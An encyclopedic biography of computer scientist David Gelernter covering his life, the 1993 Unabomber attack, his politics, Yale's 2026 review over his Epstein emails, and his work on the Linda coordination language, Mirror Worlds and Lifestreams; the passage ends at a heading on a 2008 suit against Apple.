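# David Gelernter: computer scientist, author of Mirror Worlds and critic of AI

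## Education, career and public life

David Gelernter (born March 5, 1955) is an American computer scientist and writer at Yale University. He devised Linda, a system for writing parallel programs, and later wrote books and essays against the view that the mind is a kind of software. His opinions about minds drew attention because he worked in computing. Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists, introduced him as a leading figure in the third generation of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers.

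Gelernter became known for his work on parallel programs, whose parts run at the same time, often on several processors. He later became a critic of strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and not merely imitate one. Many people who haven't read his papers or books know of him because he survived a bomb from the Unabomber in 1993, because he writes conservative polemic, or because Yale stopped him from teaching in 2026 while it reviewed his conduct over emails to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

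### From Hebrew literature to computing

Gelernter entered Yale in 1972 intending to concentrate on the sciences, according to Levy's (1995) New York Times Magazine profile, *The Unabomber and David Gelertner*. His maternal grandfather was a rabbi, and his interest in Jewish scholarship soon competed with his science courses. He graduated in 1976 with a BA and an MA, the latter in classical Hebrew literature. Levy says the BA was in religious studies, while other biographies say computer science. Both are plausible, since he took courses in both fields and singled out a computer course from his junior year as an inspiration.

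Gelernter began a doctorate in religious studies at Yale, Levy writes, and left after a year to study Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, at a yeshiva in Manhattan. He returned to computing because, he told Levy, "I was worried about how I was ever going to make a living." He enrolled at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, where his father Herbert, a pioneer of AI, was a professor. In Levy's account, Gelernter first wanted to study AI, but his father would have been his adviser. In *Drawing Life*, a 1997 C-SPAN interview, Gelernter remembered his first plan a little differently, saying he had meant to work on medical uses of computers.

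Gelernter ended up in a group studying machines with many processors working at once. The idea appealed to him as common sense. He told Levy that people naturally split up a hard job, and that a crew builds a house better than one man doing each task in turn. Arthur Bernstein supervised his thesis, *An Integrated Microcomputer Network for Experiments in Distributed Processing*, and Stony Brook awarded him the PhD in 1982. Distributed processing means dividing a computation among separate machines that exchange data over a network, and the practical difficulty is coordinating the pieces.

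Yale hired him the same year, and he has been on its faculty ever since. Linda, which he had begun as a doctoral student and developed with Nicholas Carriero, made him prominent in the 1980s. He and Carriero published a textbook on parallel programming in 1990. In *Mirror Worlds*, a 1991 book for general readers, he predicted software that would track real institutions as they changed. He called himself a "pretty mediocre" teacher in the C-SPAN interview and said his real media were painting and writing.

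### The bombing of June 1993

On the morning of June 24, 1993, Gelernter came back from a short vacation to a pile of mail in his office at Yale. One parcel looked like a doctoral dissertation. He pulled the tab, smoke escaped for a few seconds, and the parcel exploded. Theodore Kaczynski had sent it. He was a former Berkeley mathematician whom investigators called the Unabomber because his early targets were connected to universities and airlines. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 others over 17 years. Two days before the Yale explosion, another had injured a geneticist at the University of California at San Francisco.

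Gelernter first thought bombs were going off all over campus. He looked for a graduate student who often came in early, found the office dark, and decided he was bleeding too fast to wait. He walked down five flights of stairs, across a parking lot and up a small hill to the university clinic. The student newspaper, the Yale Daily News, reported in 2007 that he arrived with a blood pressure reading of zero. Doctors told him he would probably have died if he had waited for help.

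The blast damaged his lungs and other organs and destroyed most of his right hand, along with some of the muscles in the arm. He lost nearly all the sight in his right eye, and a cornea transplant later restored part of it. He spent about six weeks in hospital and guessed in 1997 that he had had around ten operations. He told C-SPAN that he still had some use of part of the hand, which he covers with a glove. The Yale Daily News reported in 2007 that he did not have the use of the hand and still felt pain every day. The thought that he would never paint again had upset him most on his own account, but he taught himself to paint left-handed.

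He soon returned to work. He revised the manuscript of *The Muse in the Machine*, a book on creativity, with both hands in bandages while his wife read it aloud. Then he turned to a history of the 1939 New York World's Fair. He told Levy that the bombing had convinced him that anything worth doing should be done at once. He said on C-SPAN that in hospital he had to face the fact that his talent, whatever its size, "isn't really in technology."

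*Drawing Life* (1997) is Gelernter's short memoir of the attack, and much of it is about the aftermath. He thought of it mainly as a dark comedy. When he came home, reporters telephoned the house up to a dozen times an hour, but the harassment bothered him less than being called a "victim" again and again. He wrote that to encourage a man to see himself as a victim is to pile bricks on his chest. He also objected to how journalists wrote about the bomber. One news magazine had called Kaczynski a "Mad Genius" on its cover, and Gelernter saw the word "mad" as a way to avoid moral judgment. He admired the police and FBI agents he met because, in his view, they treated criminals as evil, while the press treated them as curiosities.

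Cornwell (1998), in *Steeling beauty*, reported that Gelernter attended Kaczynski's first appearance at the trial in Sacramento and still said that Kaczynski should be executed. Kaczynski received a life sentence instead. In 2005 Gelernter wrote to the federal court to oppose a government plan to auction Kaczynski's papers for the benefit of some of the victims, warning of a "P.R. bonanza" for Kaczynski. Two years later he told the student newspaper that he found the auction revolting but would still have liked the other victims to get the money.

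Some journalists noticed that Gelernter, who wrote about the need for a human element in computing, shared some views with Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had tried to kill him. Even the publisher of *Drawing Life* advertised its author's "anti-technology musings". In his interviews of the 1990s, Gelernter refused to treat Kaczynski as a thinker. He did not answer the comparison point by point, and plainly thought that the bomber did not deserve such a reply. When a letter from the Unabomber reached him in April 1995, he sent it to the FBI unopened. "I don't care what his motives are," he told Levy, and he called the bomber evil but declined to call him insane. On C-SPAN he spoke of "overwhelming revulsion" and said that the man was too disgusting to keep thinking about.

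The comparison is still weak. Kaczynski wanted to destroy the industrial system, and in his letter he mocked Gelernter as one of the people building it. He wrote that the developments forecast in *Mirror Worlds* were "inevitable only because techno-nerds like you make them inevitable." Gelernter's complaint about computers was nearly the opposite. His colleague Carriero told Levy that computers disappointed Gelernter because he had a strong idea of what they could be and they never lived up to it. Gelernter's book on the World's Fair, which he had already written when the letter came, is nostalgic for a time when Americans thought of technology as heroic.

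### Politics, culture and evolution

The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, wrote in 2001 that Gelernter had begun a second career during his convalescence, as a right-wing polemicist and critic of culture. That is about right for when the career began, but the months in hospital seem to have changed what he spent his time on more than what he believed. Levy, who met him less than two years after the bombing, found him indignant about crime and the decline of American manners, and wrote that the feeling was older than the attack. Gelernter described himself then as a Roosevelt Democrat with a conservative streak, "in other words, a Republican". He also already had a taste for opposition, and says in *The Pixelated Professor*, a Washington Post profile (Schwartz, 1994), "I am always uncomfortable with an intellectual consensus."

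He became a regular contributor to the conservative press. He was an art critic and later a contributing editor at The Weekly Standard, and a contributing editor at City Journal and National Review. He also wrote a weekly column for the Los Angeles Times for seven months. He held fellowships at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and at the Shalem Center, where his field was Jewish thought. In 2003 he joined the National Council on the Arts, which advises the federal agency that funds the arts.

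*America-Lite* (2012) is Gelernter's fullest attack on his own profession. He argues that American universities have stopped trying to produce cultured graduates, and that academics now think it is their job to tell other Americans how to live and think. He presents Barack Obama's presidency as a symbol of the result. As a remedy, he proposes putting all human knowledge on servers so that people can educate themselves without going to college. The columnist Stephen Daisley, in the conservative magazine Commentary, called the book "lean, incisive, convincing". The historian Russell Jacoby, in The Chronicle of Higher Education, found too little argument in it and objected that Gelernter, who is Jewish, blamed Jewish leftists for taking over elite education and for the breakdown of patriotism and the traditional family.

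In October 2016 Gelernter endorsed Donald Trump in The Wall Street Journal. The investor Peter Thiel, a member of Trump's transition team, recommended him for science adviser to the president. Gelernter met Trump in January 2017 but did not get the job. His candidacy brought scrutiny of his views on science, particularly his doubts that human activity is changing the climate, which put him at odds with the great majority of climate scientists. The Washington Post called him "a vehement critic of modern academia", but a writer in The Atlantic called him a "pioneering polymath" and thought the Post's portrait badly misleading.

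In 2019 he went further from his field with "Giving Up Darwin", a review in the Claremont Review of Books of Stephen Meyer's *Darwin's Doubt*. Meyer's book presents the origin of animal life as a case for intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designing mind. Gelernter accepted the attack on Darwinian evolution but wrote that he "cannot accept" intelligent design, which as a theory "would seem to have a long way to go." Jeffrey Shallit, a mathematician and computer scientist, replied on his blog that the essay resembled a "greatest hits" of creationist misconceptions. Shallit pointed out that it had appeared in a political journal and cited no scientific publications, even where Gelernter wrote that "many biologists agree" or "most biologists think". The last objection is hard to answer, because an author from another discipline who rests a case on what biologists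 believe should name some of them. Declining to endorse intelligent design made Gelernter's position more cautious than Meyer's but did not fix the flaws in the case against Darwin.

### The Epstein emails and Yale's review

In late January 2026 the US Justice Department released a large collection of documents about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor. Epstein died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on federal charges of sexually abusing dozens of girls. The collection includes dozens of emails from 2009 to 2015 in which Epstein and Gelernter discussed business, art and other subjects, and arranged visits. In *The Yale Professor Who E-mailed Epstein About a “Small Goodlooking Blonde” Student*, a critical article in The Nation, Yale student Clifton (2026) writes that in April 2011 Gelernter seems to have sought Epstein's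 money and advice for a business venture.

In the October 2011 email that caused the outcry, Gelernter recommended a Yale senior to Epstein for an editorial job. After listing her experience, he described her as a "v small goodlooking blonde". He defended the email when it became public. An Associated Press report, *The same Yale professor who got wounded by a Unabomber attack wrote* (Collins, 2026), quotes his message to Jeffrey Brock, the dean of Yale's engineering school. Gelernter told Brock that Epstein was "obsessed with girls", like other unmarried billionaires and other heterosexual men, and that he had written with "the potential boss's habits in mind". He maintained that he had said nothing to dishonor the student and added, "I'm very glad I wrote the note."

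Students gathered outside his classroom on February 3, but he taught the class anyway. On February 10, he told his students that he had been "relieved" of the course, the only one he was teaching. He said the emails were the reason and objected that they were private correspondence. He also said that the student had wanted the recommendation, which was for a summer job at Epstein's private bank, and that neither of them knew at the time about Epstein's conviction three years earlier.

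Yale said in a statement that it "does not condone the action taken by the professor" or the way he said he provided recommendations for students. It announced a review of Gelernter's conduct and said he would not teach the class until the review ended. One student told Collins that the emails had shocked him, but that Gelernter's attempt to defend them surprised him most.

In September 2026 the student newspaper reported that the review was still open and that Gelernter would not teach in the fall term. Yale's directory still listed him as a professor of computer science.

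## Linda: coordinating parallel programs through a shared store

The parts of a parallel program, called processes, have to exchange data as they run. The best-known method in the 1980s was message passing, in which one process sends data to another that it names. A programmer writing a process that produces a result therefore has to work out at the same time which other process will use it. In *Linda in Context*, Carriero and Gelernter (1989) called this "thinking in simultaneities" and thought it made parallel programming harder than it needed to be.

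Linda lets parallel processes communicate through a shared store called tuple space. A tuple is an ordered list of typed values, such as `("task", 3, 0.5)`. One process adds a tuple to the store and continues running. A process that needs the data looks for a tuple with the right contents, so neither process has to name the other.

### From Stony Brook to Yale

Gelernter developed Linda for the Stony Brook network computer, an experimental machine in which many processors would work on a single problem. The group got part of the supporting software running on a four-processor prototype, but the hardware proved too crude and the project stalled.

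Accounts date Linda to 1979, 1983 or 1985, which seem to mark different stages of the work. The best single date for the idea is probably 1982. Gelernter wrote in his 1985 journal article, *Generative Communication in Linda*, that his thesis was the first description of the language. He wrote the thesis in 1982, and in August of that year he and his supervisor, Bernstein, published a conference paper on communication through a "global buffer". The 1979 date would therefore have to refer to early doctoral work that he had not yet published, while 1983 fits the first years of the project at Yale.

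At Yale, Nicholas Carriero did much of the work of making Linda run, and Gelernter called his role pivotal. In 1985 Linda still ran on only one Apollo workstation with a single processor, and Gelernter admitted that he had not shown it could be efficient on a network. In joint papers from 1986 on, he and Carriero turned the design into something other people could use.

### The four operations

Linda is a coordination language, a small set of operations that a programmer adds to an ordinary language such as C or Fortran. The ordinary language does the calculating. Linda's operations only create processes and pass data between them:

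- `out` adds a tuple to tuple space, and the process that executes it continues at once.
- `in` finds a tuple that matches a given pattern, removes it and copies its values into the process's variables. If no tuple matches, the process waits until one appears.
- `rd` works like `in` but leaves the tuple where it is.
- `eval` adds a "live" tuple. A new process computes the tuple's contents, and when it finishes, an ordinary tuple remains.

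The 1985 article covers the first three and spells `rd` as `read`. Carriero and Gelernter listed `eval` the following year but had not yet implemented it for the machine they described.

A pattern matches a tuple if both have the same number of fields, the types agree in every position, and each value given in the pattern equals the corresponding value in the tuple. A question mark precedes a variable that takes its value from the tuple. For example, `in("task", ?n, ?seconds)` can remove `("task", 3, 0.5)`, setting `n` to 3 and `seconds` to 0.5, but `in("task", 4, ?seconds)` cannot. When several tuples match, the system picks one arbitrarily, not necessarily the oldest. When two processes try to remove the same tuple with `in`, exactly one gets it.

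Gelernter called this scheme generative communication, because the sender generates an object that exists independently until some process removes it. He argued that it was a fourth basic model of communication, alongside shared variables, message passing and calls to procedures in other processes. Because a tuple has no addressee, a programmer can replace one worker with ten without changing the process that supplies them. The processes also don't have to exist at the same time. *The Linda alternative to message-passing systems* (Carriero, Gelernter and colleagues, 1994) gives the example of a calculation that leaves its output for a graphics program to collect later. This was hard to do at first because the early systems concentrated on communication inside one parallel program.

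Linda has no operation for changing a tuple in place. A process that wants to change a shared value removes the old tuple and adds a new one:

```
in("count", ?n)
out("count", n + 1)
```

Suppose the store holds `("count", 5)` and two processes must each add one to the count. With an ordinary shared variable, both might read 5 and write 6, losing one of the additions. In Linda, only one process can remove the tuple with `in`, and its absence acts as a lock. The other process finds nothing to match, so it waits until `("count", 6)` appears and then replaces it with `("count", 7)`. This is safe as long as every process that updates the count uses `in` and any process that removes the tuple puts one back. If a process crashes before putting one back, the others wait forever.

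### Sharing out the work

In their 1989 survey *How to Write Parallel Programs*, Carriero and Gelernter recommended a "master-worker" design for many jobs. A master process puts tasks in a bag, which in Linda is a collection of tuples, and identical workers repeatedly take a task, do it and return the result. The same program runs with one worker or a thousand. It also spreads the load without planning, because workers that finish sooner take more tasks.

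The arbitrary choice among matching tuples can still waste time. Suppose two workers share four tasks, which take 8, 2, 2 and 2 seconds. If one worker draws the long task first, the other does the three short ones in 6 seconds, and the job ends at 8 seconds. If both workers draw short tasks first, they finish them at 2 seconds. One then takes the last short task and sits idle from 4 seconds on, while the other works on the long task until 10 seconds.

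An ordered queue avoids this. The master numbers the tasks from longest to shortest and adds a counter tuple, `("next", 1)`. Each worker takes the counter, puts it back increased by one, and then takes the task with the number it drew. Carriero and colleagues recommended such a queue, with larger tasks first, for tasks of uneven size. It requires an extra `in` and `out` for every task, and someone has to know roughly which tasks are long. They used an unordered bag in their own example, a simulation of an oil reservoir in which the amount of computation varied greatly from one part of the grid to another and from one time step to the next.

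### Linda against Parlog86

In *Linda in Context*, a combative article, Carriero and Gelernter set out to show that Linda was simpler and more powerful than the approaches then popular. Their most lopsided comparison used the standard dining philosophers puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two chopsticks to eat. If all five pick up the left chopstick at once, nobody can ever eat. The usual solution is to let only four into the room at a time.

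In Linda, four tuples stand for room tickets and five for chopsticks. Each philosopher is a process that uses `in` to take a ticket, then the left chopstick, then the right, and returns all three with `out` after eating. The whole program, including set-up, is a little over twenty lines of C-Linda. The rival program was in Parlog86, a concurrent logic language whose programs are sets of logical rules that the computer can pursue in parallel. Part of that program alone ran to about 70 lines.

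Linda's inventors made this comparison, so it needs some care. They used a Parlog86 program that Ringwood, a proponent of that language, had published as a showpiece, rather than writing a weak one themselves. They also conceded that their Linda solution was nothing special and would work in any system with a similar kind of lock. And they printed a DNA sequence comparison program whose version in a functional language, one that bans changes to variables, was slightly shorter than the Linda version.

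Their opponents had better programs available, though. Ehud Shapiro, a leading designer of logic languages, replied within the month on an internet discussion group in *Embedding Linda and other joys of concurrent logic programming* (1989). He called Ringwood's program "embarrassingly cumbersome" and solved the puzzle in three rules of a related language. His philosophers pick up both chopsticks in one indivisible step, so they need no tickets. He then reproduced `out`, `in` and `rd` in six more rules.

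Shapiro's programs rely on a feature that Parlog86 lacked, so the original comparison may be fair to Parlog86. But Carriero and Gelernter used it to judge concurrent logic languages as a family, and it can't support a conclusion that broad. Linda kept a practical advantage, since speed is the usual reason for writing a parallel program and Shapiro admitted that his languages could not compete with C on speed.

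### Tuple space without shared memory

The more common doubt about Linda was whether it could run fast. Many parallel machines have no memory that every processor can reach. On those machines, tuple space must be split across processors, and finding one tuple might mean searching all of them.

In Gelernter's design for the Stony Brook machine, the processors formed a square grid. An `in` broadcast its request to every processor in its row, and an `out` broadcast notice of its tuple to every processor in its column. Any row crosses any column at one processor, which would detect the match and have the tuple sent. On a machine with *N* processors, each broadcast therefore had to reach only about √*N* of them.

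In *The S/Net's Linda Kernel* (1986), Carriero and Gelernter described a different design for the S/Net, a machine at AT&T Bell Laboratories whose processors shared a fast connection. Broadcasting to all the processors took no longer than sending to one, so each kept a complete copy of tuple space. `rd` searched only the local copy, but `in` had to delete the tuple from every copy. In the first version, when several processes tried to remove the same tuple, the processor that had created it decided which process got it.

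The copies used about 300 kilobytes of memory on processors that had between 600 and 1,200. The speed was encouraging. A simple `out` and the matching `in` took about 1.3 or 1.4 milliseconds. An ordinary C program took 113 seconds to multiply two 64-by-64 matrices on one processor, and Linda with one worker took 116. Adding workers, up to five, cut the time almost in proportion. The machine had only eight processors, and Carriero and Gelernter said they couldn't yet tell how Linda would do on more. *Linda and Friends*, by Ahuja, Carriero and Gelernter, reported preliminary versions on a network of MicroVAX computers and on an Intel hypercube, a machine with separate memory for each processor.

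Later systems for such machines kept each tuple in one place. Before the program ran, Linda's software sorted the tuples into classes by the number and types of their fields and gave each class a home processor. `out` sent a tuple to its home, `in` sent a pattern there, and the home processor sent the matching tuple to the process that had requested it. This took three messages, where message passing needs one. But if the same process kept collecting a class of tuples, the system moved that class's home to that process's processor while the program ran. Each later tuple then went there in a single message, even though the programmer had never named a receiver.

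### Measured speed

In 1989 Carriero and Gelernter reported good speedups through 64 processors on an Intel iPSC/2, the largest machine they had used. In the same online discussion, Michael Scott of the University of Rochester wrote that Linda was "clearly very nice" at small scale, but that its supporters had had eight years to prove it efficient at large scale and had failed. Carriero and Gelernter replied in a jointly signed message, *Scott response; Linda group bowing out* (Carriero, 1989), that several programs sped up almost linearly through 64 processors. They said they had moved to bigger machines as these became available and expected to keep doing so. This was a good defense of their record, but it could not show how Linda would perform on much larger machines.

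The 1994 paper compared Linda with message-passing systems, including PVM, which was widely used on networks of workstations. The table lists some of the paper's timings.

| Test | Linda | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip of a 100-byte message, two workstations | 7.9 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Round trip of a 1,000,000-byte message, two workstations | 3,711.5 ms | 3,479.3 ms |
| Heat-flow calculation, 16 workstations | 92.8 s | 90.0 s |
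| Heat-flow calculation, 38 workstations | 51.3 s | 54.0 s |
| Shallow-water calculation, 64 processors, Intel iPSC/2 | 116.7 s | 112.8 s |
| Shallow-water calculation, 64 processors, Intel iPSC/860 | 19.8 s | 17.7 s |
| Transfer of one byte, IBM SP1 | 1.58 ms | 0.31 ms |

Linda performed nearly as well as message passing when each processor had a lot of calculation to do between messages. It did badly on tiny messages, and on the IBM machine it took five times as long as message passing to send a single byte. Carriero and colleagues summarized their results slightly more favorably than their figures support. They put the gap for communication between workstations at 10 to 20 percent "in most cases", but it ranged from 7 to 39 percent across the five message sizes they tested. They also credited Linda with more than 90 percent of message-passing performance on the Intel machines, but the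 figure was 89 percent on 64 processors of the iPSC/860.

These objections are minor. Going from 4 to 64 processors on the iPSC/860 made the Linda program about 14 times faster, against an ideal of 16, so the old claim that tuple space had to be hopelessly slow was wrong. A more serious objection is that the results cover only one product. Scientific Computing Associates sold the version of Linda tested, and two of the paper's four authors worked or had worked there. They warned that other Linda-like systems might perform quite differently.

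### Kahn and Miller's objections

Kenneth Kahn and Mark Miller, who favored concurrent logic languages, had a more basic objection, which was that Linda programmers need two ways to communicate. The parts of a single process exchange data as in C or Fortran, while separate processes go through tuple space. Kahn and Miller wanted one language with one way to communicate at every scale. They said that Linda's camp sought uniformity across languages rather than within one, as their own camp did.

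Miller also worried that if the parts of a large system belonged to different owners but shared a single store, a faulty or hostile process could remove tuples meant for others. Linda's designers were planning a version with several tuple spaces, each of which could restrict access. Miller thought a restricted space would be much like a mailbox, which would give Linda the flaws its supporters saw in message passing.

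Carriero (1989), in *Mark Miller's S- and M-Linda*, again writing for both men, conceded the point about uniformity "in spades" but kept his position on mailboxes. He argued that ten thousand servers might have the right to collect tuples from a restricted space, and that a new generation of servers could replace the old one without the senders changing anything. That seems right, because a restricted space narrows the set of possible receivers without choosing one. His answer concerned a design, though, and the Linda systems then in use offered little security.

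Gelernter and Carriero replied in full in *Coordination languages and their Significance* (1992), arguing that computation and coordination are separate problems and that a complete programming system needs a language for each. They wrote that a computation is useless if it never communicates with anything outside itself, so coordination is more than an add-on. Keeping it separate lets programmers who use C, Fortran or Prolog learn the same few operations and keep their existing code. They also wanted one coordination language to cover files, networks and even communication between people and programs. Their own larger projects already mixed parallel machines with workstations, and they saw no reason to use different tools for each connection.

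The practical half of this case is stronger. Gelernter and Carriero pointed out that most parallel programs begin as ordinary programs that run too slowly, and that their owners don't want to rewrite them in an unfamiliar language. The wider ambition was still mostly a proposal, and they acknowledged that existing versions of Linda did not deal with the reliability and security that file systems and networks require.

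### A gap in the definition

Shapiro had also noticed in 1989 that the Linda papers never specified exactly how `in` and `rd` affect each other. The computer scientists Nadia Busi, Roberto Gorrieri and Gianluigi Zavattaro later showed that the original account of `out` was underspecified too. It could mean that the tuple is already in the store when `out` finishes, or that `out` only sends the tuple, which arrives some time later.

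The difference matters if a process can check whether a tuple is absent, as some versions of Linda allow. If a process adds a tuple and immediately looks for it, on the first reading the tuple must be there unless another process has removed it. On the second, the process may not find the tuple because it is still on its way. Busi, Gorrieri and Zavattaro proved that a small formal language built from Linda's operations can carry out any computation on the first reading but not on the second. The 1985 article is compatible with both readings. Gelernter wrote that `out` works correctly only if the tuple is in the store afterwards, but he also had the process continue immediately, on a network where information about the tuple takes time to spread.

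### Successors

Two large companies adopted the idea in the late 1990s. Sun Microsystems built JavaSpaces for its Java language, with operations called `write`, `take` and `read` in place of `out`, `in` and `rd`. Sun added transactions, which make a group of operations succeed or fail together, and time limits on stored entries. IBM's version was TSpaces. According to *IBM's T-Spaces*, a program could register for notification of events in the store, and users could set permissions for each tuple space and each operation. Those permissions partly address Miller's worry about trust.

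In 1994, the year of Linda's favorable timings, a group of manufacturers, laboratories and universities published the Message Passing Interface, or MPI, which scientific computing adopted as the standard way to program large parallel machines. Linda's speed had depended on one company's elaborate software, while MPI was an open standard with free versions and gave programmers direct control over where their data went. These advantages probably mattered more than a speed difference of a few percent either way.

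Tuple spaces have lasted longer as a research subject. COORDINATION, an academic conference on the field Gelernter and Carriero had named, began in 1996 and was still meeting in 2025.

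## Mirror Worlds and Lifestreams: from a book to a company

Gelernter wanted to use parallel programs for more than faster arithmetic. In *Mirror Worlds*, which Oxford University Press published in October 1991, he proposed software models of whole institutions, such as a hospital, a university or a city, that live data would keep up to date. Many programs would run inside such a model at once, exchanging data through Linda's tuple space. According to a Kirkus review of the book, he predicted that scientists would have such systems within ten years.

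### A city on a screen

The data would come from remote sensors and databases, according to a library journal's review of *Mirror Worlds*. In another review, the computer scientist Ernest Davis described what the user of a city model would see. A map would show how well each part of the city was performing, on a color scale between red and blue. The colors would reflect street traffic, stock prices, airport delays, subway crime, school test scores and the cleanliness of the parks. Small bulletin boards would announce public meetings and museum exhibits.

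A user curious about a school can go from the color to the details, or switch from the school's academic structure to its finances. Users can also talk to others looking at the same place, or see the place as it was in the past. Discover's *Emerging Technology* compared this to rewinding a videotape, with a city block running back to 1990 or even the late 1920s. For the 1920s, someone would first have to enter the old records.

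Gelernter hoped that mirror worlds would make people better citizens. They could find out what was happening in their community, make themselves heard, and gain what he called "topsight", a view of the whole that would lift them above the concerns of their own interest group. He was less sure that the result would be good, and ended the book with a dialogue on the question. But he had no doubt that mirror worlds were inevitable, a claim the Unabomber later mocked in his letter.

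Davis admired the book's explanations of software but thought the city map would be "an overwhelming, confusing, useless mess." Gelernter had conceded that a color is a crude measure of a school, but Davis complained instead that nobody needs school scores, airport delays and stock prices on the same map. He also wondered whether someone who visits last month's council meeting would leave a ghost there for later visitors to see. He assumed such problems had solutions, but found it curious that Gelernter showed no sign of having thought about them.

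His doubt about topsight is more serious, because it would apply even to a mirror world that worked perfectly. Davis recalled a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a poet finds a point in his basement from which he can see everywhere on earth, but still writes bad verse. A resident who sees that a school's scores are low still has to work out why, and whoever wrote the summarizing programs has already decided what counts as good performance.

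### The process trellis

Gelernter had a working example of how programs could condense large amounts of data. With Michael Factor and others at Yale, he developed the process trellis, a way of arranging many small programs in layers. They used it to build a heart and circulation monitor for intensive care. In *Real-Time Data Fusion in the Intensive Care Unit* (1991), Factor, Gelernter and colleagues started from the problem that a clinician with too many signals to watch may concentrate on a few and miss a problem in the others.

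The programs in the bottom layer read the instruments and turned their continuous waveforms into descriptions. One prototype used an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and two measures of blood pressure, one from a catheter in an artery and one from a non-invasive monitor. Programs higher up combined the descriptions to estimate the patient's physiological state, and those at the top produced diagnoses and suggestions.

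Suppose the ECG shows a heart rate of 120 while the catheter shows the pressure dropping. One program reports a fast heart rate and another reports falling pressure. A program above them combines the reports, recognizes a pattern that fits blood loss, and displays a single warning. The warning is useful only if it arrives in time, so the designers needed predictable speed as well as a lot of computing power. A mirror world of a hospital could add more layers above these, going from patients to wards to the whole building.

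Factor and colleagues offered the monitor as evidence that the trellis was a useful way to build such systems, and it is reasonable evidence of that. But finding out whether patients would do better with the monitor requires a clinical trial.

### The Web, Java and digital twins

In its description of *The Tides of Mind*, Gelernter's 2016 book on consciousness, the publisher credits Reuters with saying that *Mirror Worlds* "foresaw" the World Wide Web. The publisher also calls his research "central in the development of the Java programming language".

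The Web already existed when *Mirror Worlds* came out. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in 1989, had a server running by the end of 1990 and announced the project publicly in August 1991, two months before the book's publication. Gelernter therefore didn't predict the Web's invention, but he did describe something like its use when hardly anyone had seen it, and readers soon made the connection. Elon University's collection of early predictions about the Internet includes the book through a 1993 report that quoted Gelernter's definition of a mirror world. Harrap and Butler (1995) reviewed the book in a geology journal's column on the Internet, in a piece also titled *Mirror Worlds*.

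The Web and a mirror world both let people look into distant institutions from their own computers and meet others while doing so. But the Web has no single model of a city or a hospital. Its pages come from millions of authors, and nothing keeps them consistent with one another or with the latest sensor readings. Old versions usually disappear unless somebody archives them. Gelernter also banned advertising from his mirror worlds. Davis, the reviewer, forecast commerce better when he wrote that he would use a mirror world to shop, comparing prices from store to store and ordering by email.

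The claim about Java seems to rest more on Linda than on the book. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, named Linda as an inspiration for JavaSpaces and for Jini, Sun's system for connecting devices over a network. Both were additions to Java, which James Gosling's team at Sun had started developing in June 1991, before *Mirror Worlds* appeared. Gelernter influenced JavaSpaces, but "central" to Java is an exaggeration.

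Digital twins are closer to what he described. A digital twin is a software model of a particular physical thing, such as an engine or a patient's heart, kept current with incoming data. *Digital twin technology in cardiovascular care*, a 2026 review, describes intensive care systems that simulate a patient's circulation and warn staff before a crisis, which was also the purpose of the Yale monitor. The review classes these systems as still emerging. They go further than the trellis, because clinicians can use the simulation to assess how a patient may respond to treatment. But they have no equivalent of Gelernter's public squares, since their users are professionals looking after one patient. The resemblance doesn't show that the developers of digital twins got the idea from him.

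### Lifestreams

In 1994 Gelernter proposed a smaller project in The Washington Post: a live, time-ordered record of one person's documents. Eric Freeman, a doctoral student at Yale, developed the idea with him under the name Lifestreams and wrote his thesis on it. In *Lifestreams* (1996), Fertig, Freeman and Gelernter complained that ordinary computers force people to invent pointless file names and build folder hierarchies that soon go out of date.

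Their alternative was a single stream holding every document a person creates or receives, in chronological order. A second article from 1996, by Freeman and Gelernter in *Lifestreams*, sets out five basic operations: new, clone, transfer, find and summarize.

On Monday, a user sets the clock in the corner of the screen to Friday morning, clicks "New" and types a note. The note needs no file name or folder. Because it is dated Friday, it goes into the future section of the stream, which the screen normally hides. On Friday it slides into view as if it were new mail. The user can also send a copy to a colleague, who won't see it before Friday unless they set their clock forward.

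As newer documents arrive, the note moves into the past, where it eventually becomes read-only. Months later the user searches for "budget" and gets a substream, a temporary collection of every matching document. The note stays where it was and can belong to several substreams at once. If the user keeps the substream, new documents about the budget join it as they arrive. A mailbox is a substream of documents that other people wrote.

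The last operation condenses a substream into one new document, whose form depends on the contents. A set of tasks that included the budget note could become a to-do list ordered by priority. The prototype could turn records of phone calls into a report and the daily prices of an imaginary share portfolio into a chart. On screen, the stream looked like a stack of overlapping pages that receded into the distance. Moving the mouse over a page gave a glimpse of it, a feature that later mattered in court.

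Freeman and Gelernter chose time because they thought it came closest to a "universal skeleton-key for stored experience". That is plausible for many searches, since people often remember roughly when something happened. But people also use places as reminders, for example by leaving an unfinished letter where they will see it. Freeman and Gelernter dismissed this habit as "a mere coping strategy" for people who had nothing better.

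Freeman and Gelernter had no comparison with ordinary folders to support that. The prototype served "a few local users" at Yale. Each server could handle three or four people at a time, with around 5,000 documents in a stream, perhaps a year or two of an average user's material. Freeman and Gelernter reported that the first users found the system valuable and didn't want to give it up, but they didn't report how many users there were or how quickly people found things. Early users in the department where a system is built are also more likely than most people to put up with its faults.

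In *Machine Beauty* (1998), Gelernter explained the principle behind designs like Lifestreams. He argued that a beautiful machine joins simplicity with power, and that such beauty is the best defense against complexity in software. Lifestreams fits this description well, replacing folders, a mailbox and a calendar with one stream and a few operations. But its power comes almost entirely from searching. A user who can't remember a word in a document or its approximate date has to look through a very long stack, and Freeman and Gelernter admitted that nobody can look at 10,000 documents at once and learn anything useful.

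### Scopeware

By 1997 Freeman and Gelernter thought that streams would suit companies as well as individuals. They wrote in another article titled *Lifestreams* that they were beginning to explore this use. They helped found Mirror Worlds Technologies in New Haven, where Gelernter was chief scientist, according to Edge. At the company's offices he told Discover that he wanted his stored life to be "life-shaped", with a past, a present and a future.

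The company released its main product, Scopeware, in March 2001. The software arranged a user's files in time-based streams and made them available over networks and on different kinds of devices. Few customers bought it. The company closed on May 15, 2004, and withdrew its software.

Weeks later, in June 2004, Steve Jobs demonstrated Spotlight, a search feature Apple was building into its Macintosh operating system. The timing suggests one of Scopeware's difficulties. Its customers had to buy and install a separate program to organize their files, while Apple could put a search tool on every machine it sold.

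### The 2008 suit against Apple

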